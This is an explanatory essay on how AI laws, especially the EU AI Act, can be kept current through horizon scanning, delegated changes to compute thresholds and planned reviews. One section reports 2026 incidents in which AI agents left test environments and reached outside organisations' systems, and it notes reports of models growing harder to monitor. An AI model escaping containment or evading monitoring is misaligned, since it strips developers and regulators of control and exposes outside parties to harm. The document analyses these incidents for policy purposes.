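# Horizon scanning, delegated technical updating and falsification triggers in AI regulation

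## How AI rules lose touch with the risks they target

Legislators who write a law on artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide in advance which systems deserve a regulator's attention, based on what they know at the time. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026. It singles out some AI systems by what people use them for, and some AI models by the amount of computation used to build them. Both criteria rest on assumptions about where danger comes from, and as AI changes, those assumptions can become false while the law stays in force.

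Four main tools can correct a law in that position. Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of developments that current rules don't cover. Delegated powers let an executive body, such as the European Commission, change technical details of a law without going back to the legislature. A mandatory review of threat models requires officials to re-examine, at set times, how they expect an actor or a system to cause a specific harm. A falsification trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that counts as refuting the idea of risk behind the law if it occurs. These tools correct different faults, and telling the faults apart requires knowing how lawmakers choose the targets of such laws.

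### Proxies and thresholds

Nobody can directly measure the risk of an AI model, such as the probability that it will help someone attack a power grid next year. Legislators therefore pick a proxy, a measurable quantity they expect to rise and fall with the risk. Speed limits work the same way. Police can't measure danger from the roadside, so they measure speed, even though a careful driver at 60 may be safer than a drunk one at 40.

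A proxy usually comes with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds that value under closer scrutiny. For example, US regulators treat banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important, and the EU has special duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users. Thresholds are always somewhat arbitrary because most risks grow gradually. They also draw attention to what officials can measure, even where much of the risk can't be measured.

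Bommasani and colleagues see four quantities that a rule could use to decide which AI models it covers: the size of the developer, the cost of building the model, its test results, and its use in the world. Developer size is a poor measure because companies with few employees build some of the most influential models. The other three become known at different times. A developer can estimate cost before building starts, but can get test results only once the model is finished and count users only after release. The timing matters because some duties only make sense early. A rule about handling training data, for example, does little good if the developer learns after release that it applied.

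Policymakers have mostly chosen a measure of the resources used to build a model, training compute. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well on a large body of data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 used a training cost of $100 million.

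Compute has practical advantages. There are fairly settled methods for counting it, and whoever runs the data centre can in principle check the developer's count. Developers also know the figure early, because they have to plan and reserve computing resources before training begins. EU legislators make this point in the Act's preamble, as shown on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page.

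The AI Act uses the 10^25 line to sort general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and fit into many different downstream products. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are examples. Some of these models carry "systemic risk", a risk specific to their high-impact capabilities, which are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the models.

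Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text consolidated to July 2026, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The company behind the model can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Compute therefore serves as a first filter, which is the only role Bommasani and colleagues think it can play well.

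The design still pairs a relative legal concept with a fixed compute threshold. The most advanced models of 2026 are not those of 2024, so the threshold was bound to become outdated. The legislators knew this. *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's text, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" of capability and describes the threshold as an initial one. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise allows the set of models with systemic risk to change as the state of the art advances and society adapts.

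### Wrong number, wrong list, wrong theory

A proxy rests on a claim about where serious harm comes from, here called the law's risk theory. The law's scope and duties make sense only if this theory is roughly right. The theory behind the Act's rules on general-purpose models is that systemic risk comes from very high capabilities, which in turn come from very large amounts of training compute.

The mildest fault is a wrong number. The proxy still follows the risk, but the line sits too high or too low. Suppose researchers find a training method that reaches the same capabilities with a tenth of the computation. A model that once needed slightly more than 10^25 FLOP now needs slightly more than 10^24, and it slips under the line although it is just as capable. The opposite can happen too. As computing gets cheaper, more and more developers cross the line with models that no longer rank among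 the most advanced, and they take up the regulator's time. Moving the number repairs either fault, and delegated powers let the Commission move it without a new law. (Whether 10^25 itself now needs moving is a matter of dispute.)

Much of the AI Act works through lists of practices and uses, and a list can omit something dangerous or keep something that no longer matters. For this reason, the Commission has to review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year (European Commission, 2025). The 2026 amendment added two practices to the list of prohibited ones, and both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). Horizon scanning can find what a list lacks, but somebody must then have the power to change the list. Adding the two prohibitions took a full regulation of the Parliament and the Council.

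When the theory behind a rule is wrong, the proxy no longer tracks the risk, and changing the threshold will not help. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes an example from US air pollution policy. Early concern centred on visible black smoke, so officials measured all suspended particles together. Studies later found that smaller particles had the strongest association with ill health, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) moved the standard to particles under 10 micrometres across, then to those under 2.5 micrometres. A stricter limit on total particles would have worked less well, because a city could have met it by removing coarse dust and leaving the fine particles in the air. The present standard is also provisional, because the particles' chemistry or structure may turn out to matter more than their size.

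Training compute could fail in a similar way, at either the link from compute to capability or the link from capability to harm. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers are shifting computation from training to inference, the stage at which a finished model answers questions. If a model gets much of its ability from long computation at that stage, two models with equal training compute can differ greatly in what they can do, which weakens the first link. They also note that training compute does not reflect how a model spreads through the economy. If harm depends mostly on how widely people rely on a model, capability is a poor proxy for harm.

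Falsification triggers and mandatory reviews of threat models address this third fault. In a review, officials must ask whether the theory still holds, and with a trigger they commit in advance to what evidence would show that it doesn't. Horizon scanning may turn up the first evidence against a theory, but officials don't have to act on that evidence alone.

In practice it can be hard to tell whether a compute threshold has the wrong number or rests on the wrong theory. Suppose a regulator discovers one dangerous model that used only 10^24 FLOP. The threshold may be too high, or compute may no longer predict danger, and a single case can't show which. The regulator would have to look at many models and check whether a different threshold would again separate most of the dangerous ones from most of the rest. If it would, the number is wrong. If dangerous and harmless models are mixed together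 at every level of compute, the theory is wrong, and moving the threshold will only change which models are misclassified.

### How the AI Act acquired a second theory

The theory behind the AI Act has already failed once, while the Act was still a bill. Madiega (2023), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, writes that the Commission's proposal of April 2021 focused on "the specific utilisation of AI systems". The proposal sorted systems into tiers of unacceptable, high and limited risk. The theory was that harm comes from use. The same statistical technique might be harmless in a spam filter and dangerous in a program that ranks job applicants, so the rules should depend on what the software is used for.

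Regulating AI through a list of uses works for software with one job. A large language model, however, can draft letters, write code and rank applicants, and its developer doesn't decide which of these a customer will ask for. The list can cover a customer who uses the model to rank applicants, but it deals less well with a defect in the model itself. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that such a defect can spread to every setting where people deploy the model.

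The legislators changed the Act in stages. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a new title for AI systems with many possible purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. In the final negotiations a year later, France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models. Agence Europe reported that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The finished Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and that chapter took effect in August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

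Adding generality to the list of high-risk uses would have made little sense, because generality isn't a use. The legislators needed a different kind of measure and a different kind of duty, addressed to the developer of the model. One could still object that the list was only missing an entry, and the objection is partly right. The legislators kept the tiers of use, so they evidently judged the first theory incomplete rather than simply false.

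The timing was also lucky, because the bill was still open and ordinary amendment was enough. The same correction is harder once a law is in force. The Commission's delegated power under Article 51 covers thresholds, benchmarks and indicators, so a new chapter would need new legislation. The 2026 amendment shows that the EU can reopen the Act within two years, but it was meant to deal with practical problems such as missing technical standards.

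### The Collingridge dilemma and planned adaptation

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people could control it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He wrote in his book that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He advised decision-makers to deal with this problem by keeping several options open, preferring choices they can reverse, and continuing to look for their own errors.

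Experience since then supports the milder reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, credits industrial democracies with considerable success against pollution, air accidents and even nuclear accidents. Often a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, as when a new engine emits known gases. In aviation and nuclear power the mechanisms were harder to foresee, but a small number of competent organisations could build in several layers of safety. The article finds that control is harder when the mechanism is newly identified, when the risk depends on how society responds, or when the capability is diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI plausibly presents all three difficulties, although control is made easier by the fact that only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models.

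Waiting for better knowledge also carries the risk of acting too late. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with an epidemic, in which closing borders does the most good early, when officials know least, and may achieve little once the disease has spread. If the comparison holds, legislators will often have to act on a theory they expect to revise.

Planned adaptation is a way of doing this deliberately. McCray and colleagues use the term only for programmes in which the regulator has committed beforehand to reassess an existing policy from scratch and somebody systematically tries to gather new facts for the reassessment. They searched US federal regulation, mainly in the environment, health and safety, and found 32 initiatives that were supposed to revisit old rules, but only five qualified. Six of the rejected cases were official promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they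 could not confirm that any agency had kept one. In other cases, agencies studied their rules but did not change them. The road safety agency, for instance, published studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had led to a revision.

The five programmes cover air pollutants, civil aviation, drug safety, and human and animal nutrition. Congress requires a scientific review of each air pollutant standard every five years. The EPA has often run late, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders, but it had still revised the particle standard three times between 1980 and the survey. Aviation reviews follow accidents rather than a fixed schedule, and the National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil air accident.

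In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work apart from those who decide whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also stress that a coming review gives people a reason to fund research on whether a decision was right, which they have little reason to do if everyone regards the decision as permanent. Congress funded a ten-year programme of research on particles with the reviews in mind. The informal survey by McCray and colleagues shows that planned adaptation is feasible and rare, but it doesn't test whether such programmes produce better rules than the alternatives.

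The AI Act partly meets this definition because it commits the EU in advance to regular reviews. But according to Kolt and colleagues, neither the Act nor other prominent AI frameworks specify what information would lead to a change. It is unclear, for example, what the EU would have to learn before adding a use to the high-risk list or removing one. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, since rules that try to anticipate every contingency also tend to fail.

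### The case for rules that hold still

Frequent correction has drawbacks that give agencies reason to resist it. McCray and colleagues question whether it is fair to make people obey a rule today that the agency may relax or repeal tomorrow. A company that expects a rule to disappear will put off complying. A court has to establish which version of a rule applied on the day in question, and every revision adds a version. Agencies also worry that changing rules often will make them look weak or open to political pressure, and they have small budgets for writing rules.

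Even the groups that lost the argument over a rule mostly don't seem to want to reopen it. McCray and colleagues speculate that firms would prefer a poorly conceived rule to a changing one that upsets their business plans, while public-interest groups fear that richer opponents would wear them down if every old rule were open to repeated challenge. If they are right, this would explain why outsiders such as Congress, rather than the agencies or the lobbies, imposed the adaptive programmes that exist.

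The 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines. A company that had spent money to meet the earlier date may well have gained nothing over a competitor that waited.

McCray and colleagues suggest keeping planned adaptation for areas with major factual uncertainty or very large stakes. AI seems to qualify on both counts, but some corrections burden companies more than others. A change of proxy is much harder to plan for than a threshold that moves on a known timetable. It can bring a developer under the law for the first time, or leave a company with years of compute records that regulators no longer need.

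## Horizon scanning: looking for risks the rules miss

Officials can't correct a law until somebody notices what is wrong with it. Horizon scanners regularly collect signals, which are single observations suggesting that a risk is appearing, growing, moving or fading, and bring the few that matter to someone who can act on them. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes a procedure that British civil servants can follow.

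GO-Science contrasts horizon scanning with forecasting models, which extend past trends and assume that the system will keep working as it does now. Such a model might predict fairly well how many AI models will exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2028, but it would not show that training compute had stopped mattering. Scanners look for changes in the system itself, so they have a better chance of finding evidence against the theory of risk behind a law.

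### From a question to a pile of signals

A scan begins with a scoping question, which sets the subject and the period. GO-Science gives the example of transport, where a team that studies only the future of the car will probably miss other ways people may come to travel. The wording matters just as much when officials want to test a law. Suppose the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, asked which models on the EU market will have dangerous capabilities by 2030. That wording builds in the AI Act's own assumption that danger comes from very capable models after their release. Scanners could answer the question well without looking at models that a company uses only internally, or at weaker models that millions of people rely on. It would be safer to ask how AI could cause large-scale harm in the EU by 2030, whether or not the Act applies.

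The organisers then recruit scanners, at first no more than ten, with different backgrounds and some from outside the organisation. The scanners read other published scans, academic and trade journals, foreign newspapers, blogs and social media, and they interview experts. GO-Science recommends interviewing people on different sides of a debate. AI regulators have particular reason to seek different perspectives, because a team made up entirely of specialists in large models may read widely and still pick out only news about large models. A hospital's IT manager or a fraud investigator would notice other things.

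Each scanner writes roughly one page a week, explaining what the signal is, how it relates to the question and why it seems important. On the government's model form, *Horizon Scanning* (2024), the scanner also rates the scale of the impact and the certainty of the outcome from 1 to 5, estimates when the effect will come, and picks a category: political, economic, social, technological, legislative or environmental. The organisers count the signals in each category to make sure that no single one, such as technology, is crowding out the others.

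When in doubt, scanners should include an idea. At this pace, ten people produce 60 pages in six weeks, which would be about 500 a year. Nobody with the power to change a law will read 500 warnings, so most of the remaining work is discarding signals.

### Choosing the signals that matter

In GO-Science's procedure, the scanners meet for half a day and place each development on a grid of likelihood and impact, each scored from 1 to 5. The grid distinguishes an unlikely disaster (1 × 5) from a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1), which would get the same result if the scores were multiplied, as many organisations do. Developments that are both likely and serious are vital for planning, while likely but minor ones only need managing. The scanners also ask how new each development is to the organisation and whether current policies fully account for it. About four to eight developments go into the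 final report, including some that are unlikely but would be very serious.

Where experts disagree or the facts are unclear, the organisers can use the Delphi method, in which a panel answers several rounds of questions anonymously. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. GO-Science suggests 12 to 16 experts. In the first round, each expert names around ten emerging issues, and the organisers group similar answers. In the second, each expert picks the ten most important issues from the combined list, without ranking them. The organisers send roughly the top 40% by votes to a third round, in which the experts score each issue for importance and, optionally, for how urgently it needs a policy response. The two scores can differ a lot, because an issue of modest importance may still need a quick decision.

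The organisers then average the scores, so a Delphi panel can lose the very warning a regulator needs. If fifteen experts share the theory of risk behind the law and one doesn't, the dissenter's issue will rank near the bottom. GO-Science partly deals with this by telling organisers not to report only the highest-scoring issues, since a low score may point to a future controversy. Delphi is also slow, ideally taking three to six months. That delay matters little in a study of food supply over ten years, but a whole generation of AI models can appear in that time.

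Conservation biologists have run this kind of filter every year since 2009. In the latest round, described in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026), 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers scored 96 issues, discussed the 35 highest-ranked at a workshop and chose 15. The organisers look for issues that are new and specific and have a realistic chance of mattering, according to Applied Ecologists Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019). By this standard, invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic is a good issue because somebody can respond to it, while "AI agents may become dangerous" would be a poor one. The scan's budget was only £9,000 a year, so cost is hardly an obstacle for a regulator.

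A fixed quota of 15 issues keeps readers from getting too many warnings, but the panel has to fill it even when there are few good candidates and drop good ones when there are many. A regulator could keep the rejected issues on file and score them again when new evidence arrives, which would take little work.

### Scenarios and the handover

Some developments are important, but their outcome is uncertain. GO-Science recommends using these to build scenarios, usually four short descriptions of different futures, and testing a policy against each. For AI, one uncertainty might be whether a few companies or hundreds can build dangerous models, and another whether most of the serious harm happens before or after a model's release. Combining them gives four futures, and officials can ask which of a law's duties would still work in each. A duty that starts when a company puts a model on the market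 would do little in the two futures where the harm comes earlier, and a small supervisory staff would struggle in the two with hundreds of developers. Officials can learn this without knowing which future is likely, but they have to pick the right uncertainties.

Finally, the scanners hand over their findings, and many scans probably fail at this point. GO-Science says foresight work has an effect when decision-makers take part in it rather than receive a finished report, and it recommends planning in advance how officials will use the results. But its model form has boxes for the submitter, the sources and the keywords, and none for the person who would have to act, so a finding can be correct and well documented without anyone being responsible for acting on it. A regulator could easily add two boxes, one for the official or institution with the power to fix the problem and one for the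 date by which it must reply. The reply could be a refusal with reasons, which would still make the same signal harder to ignore a year later.

### Who scans for AI

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) consulted parliamentary staff and experts at more than 60 higher education institutions for its *Horizon Scan 2024* (2024). It used a version of the Delphi method to identify issues, cluster them and set priorities. It published the results by policy area, including one set on digital technology, innovation and science. POST serves Parliament, so its findings reach people who can question ministers and amend bills, but no regulator has to respond to them.

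In the EU, the AI Office does some scanning itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Office presented a review of technological developments to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial interests. The review covered AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Two days later the AI Board, which represents the member states, also discussed technological developments. A Scientific Panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert", a formal warning that lets the Commission investigate but doesn't oblige it to.

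The AI Office both scans for risks and enforces the Act, so its findings can reach enforcers quickly, which is a clear advantage over POST. But officials who apply the Act every day may well come to think in its categories and overlook risks outside them. The Scientific Panel can help if its members come from different areas of AI research.

Outside government, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, runs a standing panel on AI called LEAP. The panel has no official mandate, and nobody has to reply to it. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes the panel's forecasts of, among other things, scores on a hard programming test and the share of beginners among new employees at large technology companies. The institute reports how much the panellists disagree as well as their median forecast, which is useful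 to regulators because the median can look reassuring even when a quarter of the panel expects something far more dramatic.

### How often scans and forecasts are right

Few people go back and check a published scan, but the conservation group did so after ten years. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) followed the 15 topics from the group's 2009 scan through the scientific literature and the news. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. So 11 of the 15 warnings, or 73%, were at least moderately right. Awareness of most of the issues, and involvement in them, had also grown among 12 conservation organisations.

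This is encouraging, but the group graded its own work, and publishing the scan may have drawn attention to the topics. The review also covers only the issues the panel chose, so it can't show whether the rejected issues did just as well, in which case the scoring added nothing. The 73% also doesn't measure how many important developments never reached the list, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

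Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check because they usually give a number and a date. For a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with events:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
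| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

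The forecasters did well on general ability and worse on cyber ability and revenue, which are closer to what a regulator needs to know. They also predicted whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels it gives its own models. They put the chance of a rise at 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomous behaviour, and both rose. They put it at 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that level rose too. Epoch AI thinks they missed this mainly because they underestimated how much a model could help people without expertise. Even though half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, the group underestimated the revenue by almost half.

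Forecasters did worse in an older tournament. In 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI tests, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. These figures overstate how badly the forecasters did, because all four tests reflect the same general progress and the results were closer to one large surprise than to four separate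 ones.

Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in its own detailed scenario, *AI 2027*. In the 2022 tournament, people were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. The State of AI Report, an investor's annual review, gives itself a score of 57% on 69 predictions, counting partial hits as half. Its predictions were most accurate on companies and products and least accurate on geopolitics and investment, where it scored only 38%. A regulator therefore can't just assume that everything will happen earlier than experts forecast.

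Combining forecasts helps more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, and even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, where simple rules do well, so the results are weak evidence about AI forecasting in particular.

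*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes regular contests in forecasting AI developments 6 to 24 months ahead, with the scores determining how much each person's long-range forecasts count. Giving more weight to people with a good record could work well for short-range questions. It may change very little for long-term dangers, because the more accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament held much the same range of views about risks by 2100 as the less accurate ones.

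### Forecasts from the developers

The EU also obtains forecasts from AI companies. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models divide risks into tiers, mainly according to what a model can do. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. For example, a company whose best model can find simple software flaws might estimate when a later one will be able to carry out a whole cyberattack alone. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

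Developers know their own training plans and unpublished test results, so their estimates of when their models will reach a new tier could be better than any outsider's. If several companies expected to reach one within the same half-year, the AI Office could hire specialists and prepare tests before the models arrived. In March 2026 the Commission discussed aggregating the estimates across the industry.

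Combining the dates would take more than a median, because each signatory defines its own tiers. One company's third tier may correspond to another's second, in which case the combined date would have no clear meaning. Companies can also change their definitions. The survey that Epoch AI analysed included a question about OpenAI's risk level for persuasion that could not be resolved because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. The Commission would need at least a few common tiers that stay the same from year to year.

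A median also removes only the errors that differ between companies. If every developer underestimates how much a model can help an amateur, the combined estimate will have the same error. The Code allows signatories to take account of joint forecasts and surveys, which may improve each estimate but makes the estimates less independent. Companies may also be tempted to give late dates, since an early one could lead to questions. After a year or two, the Commission could check for this by publishing a comparison of the estimates with what happened. Because the tiers depend mostly on capability, the estimates rest on the same theory of risk as the Act. They can show that a known danger will arrive early, but they're unlikely to reveal a danger that arises in a different way.

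### The agents that left their test environments

An example of such a danger came in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software on their own) left test environments and reached the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported incidents of this kind, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

Lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act applied. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, and that it was a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The Act is mainly product law, so many of its duties depend on a company offering something to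 customers.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. A Commission official later said, more narrowly, that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase but could once an escaped model affected the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although that phrase most naturally describes a deliberate test outside the laboratory.

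Scannell's reading fits the words of the exemption better, while the Commission's better fits the purpose of the rules on systemic risk. It would be odd if a developer had to plan for losing control of a model but the regulator could do nothing when that happened a month before release. The answer may also depend on the model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's July incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

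A scan at the start of 2026 could have found the legal problem in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a December 2025 memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It examines four ways of reading the Act so that it covers models used only inside a company, along with the objections, including the research exemption. A scanner asking about models on the EU market would have put the memorandum aside as irrelevant, but one looking for harm of any origin could have written a specific entry, such as "the Act may not apply when a model causes harm during testing".

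The scanner might have rated the impact at 4 or 5 and the likelihood at 2. On GO-Science's grid that makes it a medium to low risk, and it would have reached the final report only because the report should include some unlikely but serious developments. In May, OpenAI models left a test environment and interacted with an outside software service, which should have raised the likelihood score sharply. But according to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI didn't submit the report the Act required. A scan that relied on official incident reports would therefore have kept the old score. A six-month Delphi study that began in January would have finished only shortly before the July incident.

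Several institutions could have acted on the finding, and each could easily have left it to the others. The Commission could have added its reading of the exemption to its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, though a court might later have disagreed. Parliament and the Council could have changed the exemption while they were amending the Act in the first half of 2026. The AI Office could have asked developers how they contained their agents, but it couldn't yet compel an answer. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, days after the July incident became public, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

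Hindsight makes this signal look clearer than it was. In January 2026 the memorandum was one legal analysis among many, and a scan that flagged every such analysis would have produced more warnings than the Commission could handle. A scan could have settled the legal question, or at least started to, before anyone needed the answer, but it could not have predicted which company's agent would escape, or when.

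By October the AI Office was using its new powers. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. That month the Scientific Panel warned the Commission that many incidents may go unreported, and that leading developers were building ever more powerful models without adequate security. In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk describes. Those reports are an early signal of a different problem, and this time they reached an office with the power to require an answer.

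## Delegated powers: changing a threshold without a new law

Officials who learn that a legal threshold is out of date still need the authority to change it. Normally only the legislature can amend a law. In the EU, the Commission must propose the amendment, and the Parliament and the Council must agree on the whole text. For certain technical details, the Commission can instead adopt a delegated act, which is as binding as the law it amends.

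### What the EU treaty allows

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows a law to empower the Commission to adopt delegated acts that supplement or amend "certain non-essential elements" of that law (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2016). The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Legislators may not delegate the essential elements.

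Article 290 doesn't define "essential", but the EU's Court of Justice gave a test in 2012, in a case about patrols at the EU's sea borders. The Council had adopted rules for the patrols as an implementing measure instead of a new law. The Court annulled them because giving border guards power over people aboard ships required political choices between conflicting interests, which belong to the legislature.

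A compute threshold also affects conflicting interests, since raising it spares some developers costly duties and leaves more models unsupervised. But the legislators already made the main choice when they decided that the most advanced models should carry extra duties, and Article 51 binds the Commission to that choice. The Commission may move the threshold to keep up with the state of the art, but not, for example, to help European companies compete.

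### From draft to entry into force

Under Article 51(3), in the European Commission's text, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The article gives two examples of developments that could make an amendment necessary: better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission therefore has a duty to act, but it has no deadline and decides for itself when an amendment is necessary. As of November 2026, it had not used the power.

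The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission first drafts the new threshold and consults experts chosen by each member state. Under a 2016 agreement between the institutions, the Parliament and the Council receive the draft at the same time as those experts, and the Commission normally invites public comments for four weeks. It then adopts the act and immediately notifies the Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months, and they can end it early if both tell the Commission they won't object.

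If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 1 March 2027, the change could take effect around 1 June, or around 1 September with an extension. If the new threshold were lower, developers of newly covered models would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that they would meet it.

Either the Parliament or the Council can stop the act by objecting. According to EUR-Lex, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. The Parliament has 720 seats, so 361 members have to vote for an objection, and anyone who abstains or stays away in effect helps the Commission. In the Council, at least 20 of the 27 governments have to object, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Neither institution can rewrite the act, so a member who wants a different threshold can only vote to keep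 the old one.

Using a delegated act instead of a new law can save only a little time. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026. The full legislative procedure therefore took less than eight months, although everyone was hurrying because the deadline for high-risk systems was approaching. A delegated act could take about as long, counting drafting, consultation and an extended objection period. Its bigger advantage is that it takes effect if Parliament and the Council do nothing, whereas a bill fails. A bill also gives every government and lobby group a chance to bargain over other parts of the law.

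### How long the power lasts

The Commission received the power over the threshold for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, by about the end of October 2028. The Parliament and the Council then have until about the end of April 2029, six months later, to oppose an extension. If neither does, the power continues for another five years.

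Tacit extension settles an old argument over Article 290, which requires a law to define the duration of a delegated power. Some legislators took this to mean that the power should expire on a set date. The European Commission argued against strict cut-off dates in *Annexes to COM(2009)673* (2009) because it would have to keep proposing new laws just to renew its powers. With tacit extension, legislators get a regular opportunity to end the power, but it doesn't lapse just because somebody forgot to renew it.

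The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, with effect from the day after publication. Revocation is more useful as a threat before the Commission acts than as a remedy afterwards, because it leaves existing delegated acts in force. If the Parliament disliked a threshold adopted a year earlier, revoking the power wouldn't restore the old one. It would only prevent the Commission from changing the new one, and any further correction would then need a law.

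### What the Commission can and can't change

Fourteen paragraphs of the AI Act now give the Commission power to adopt delegated acts. Many concern paperwork, such as the technical documentation that developers must keep. The most important ones for correcting the Act's idea of risk are in this table, along with two changes that the Commission can't make:

| Change | Who decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
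| Training-compute threshold | Commission | The new figure must reflect the state of the art |
| Criteria for designating a single model | Commission | It may specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII |
| High-risk uses | Commission | New uses must fall within areas already on the list |
| Prohibited practices | Parliament and Council | A new law |
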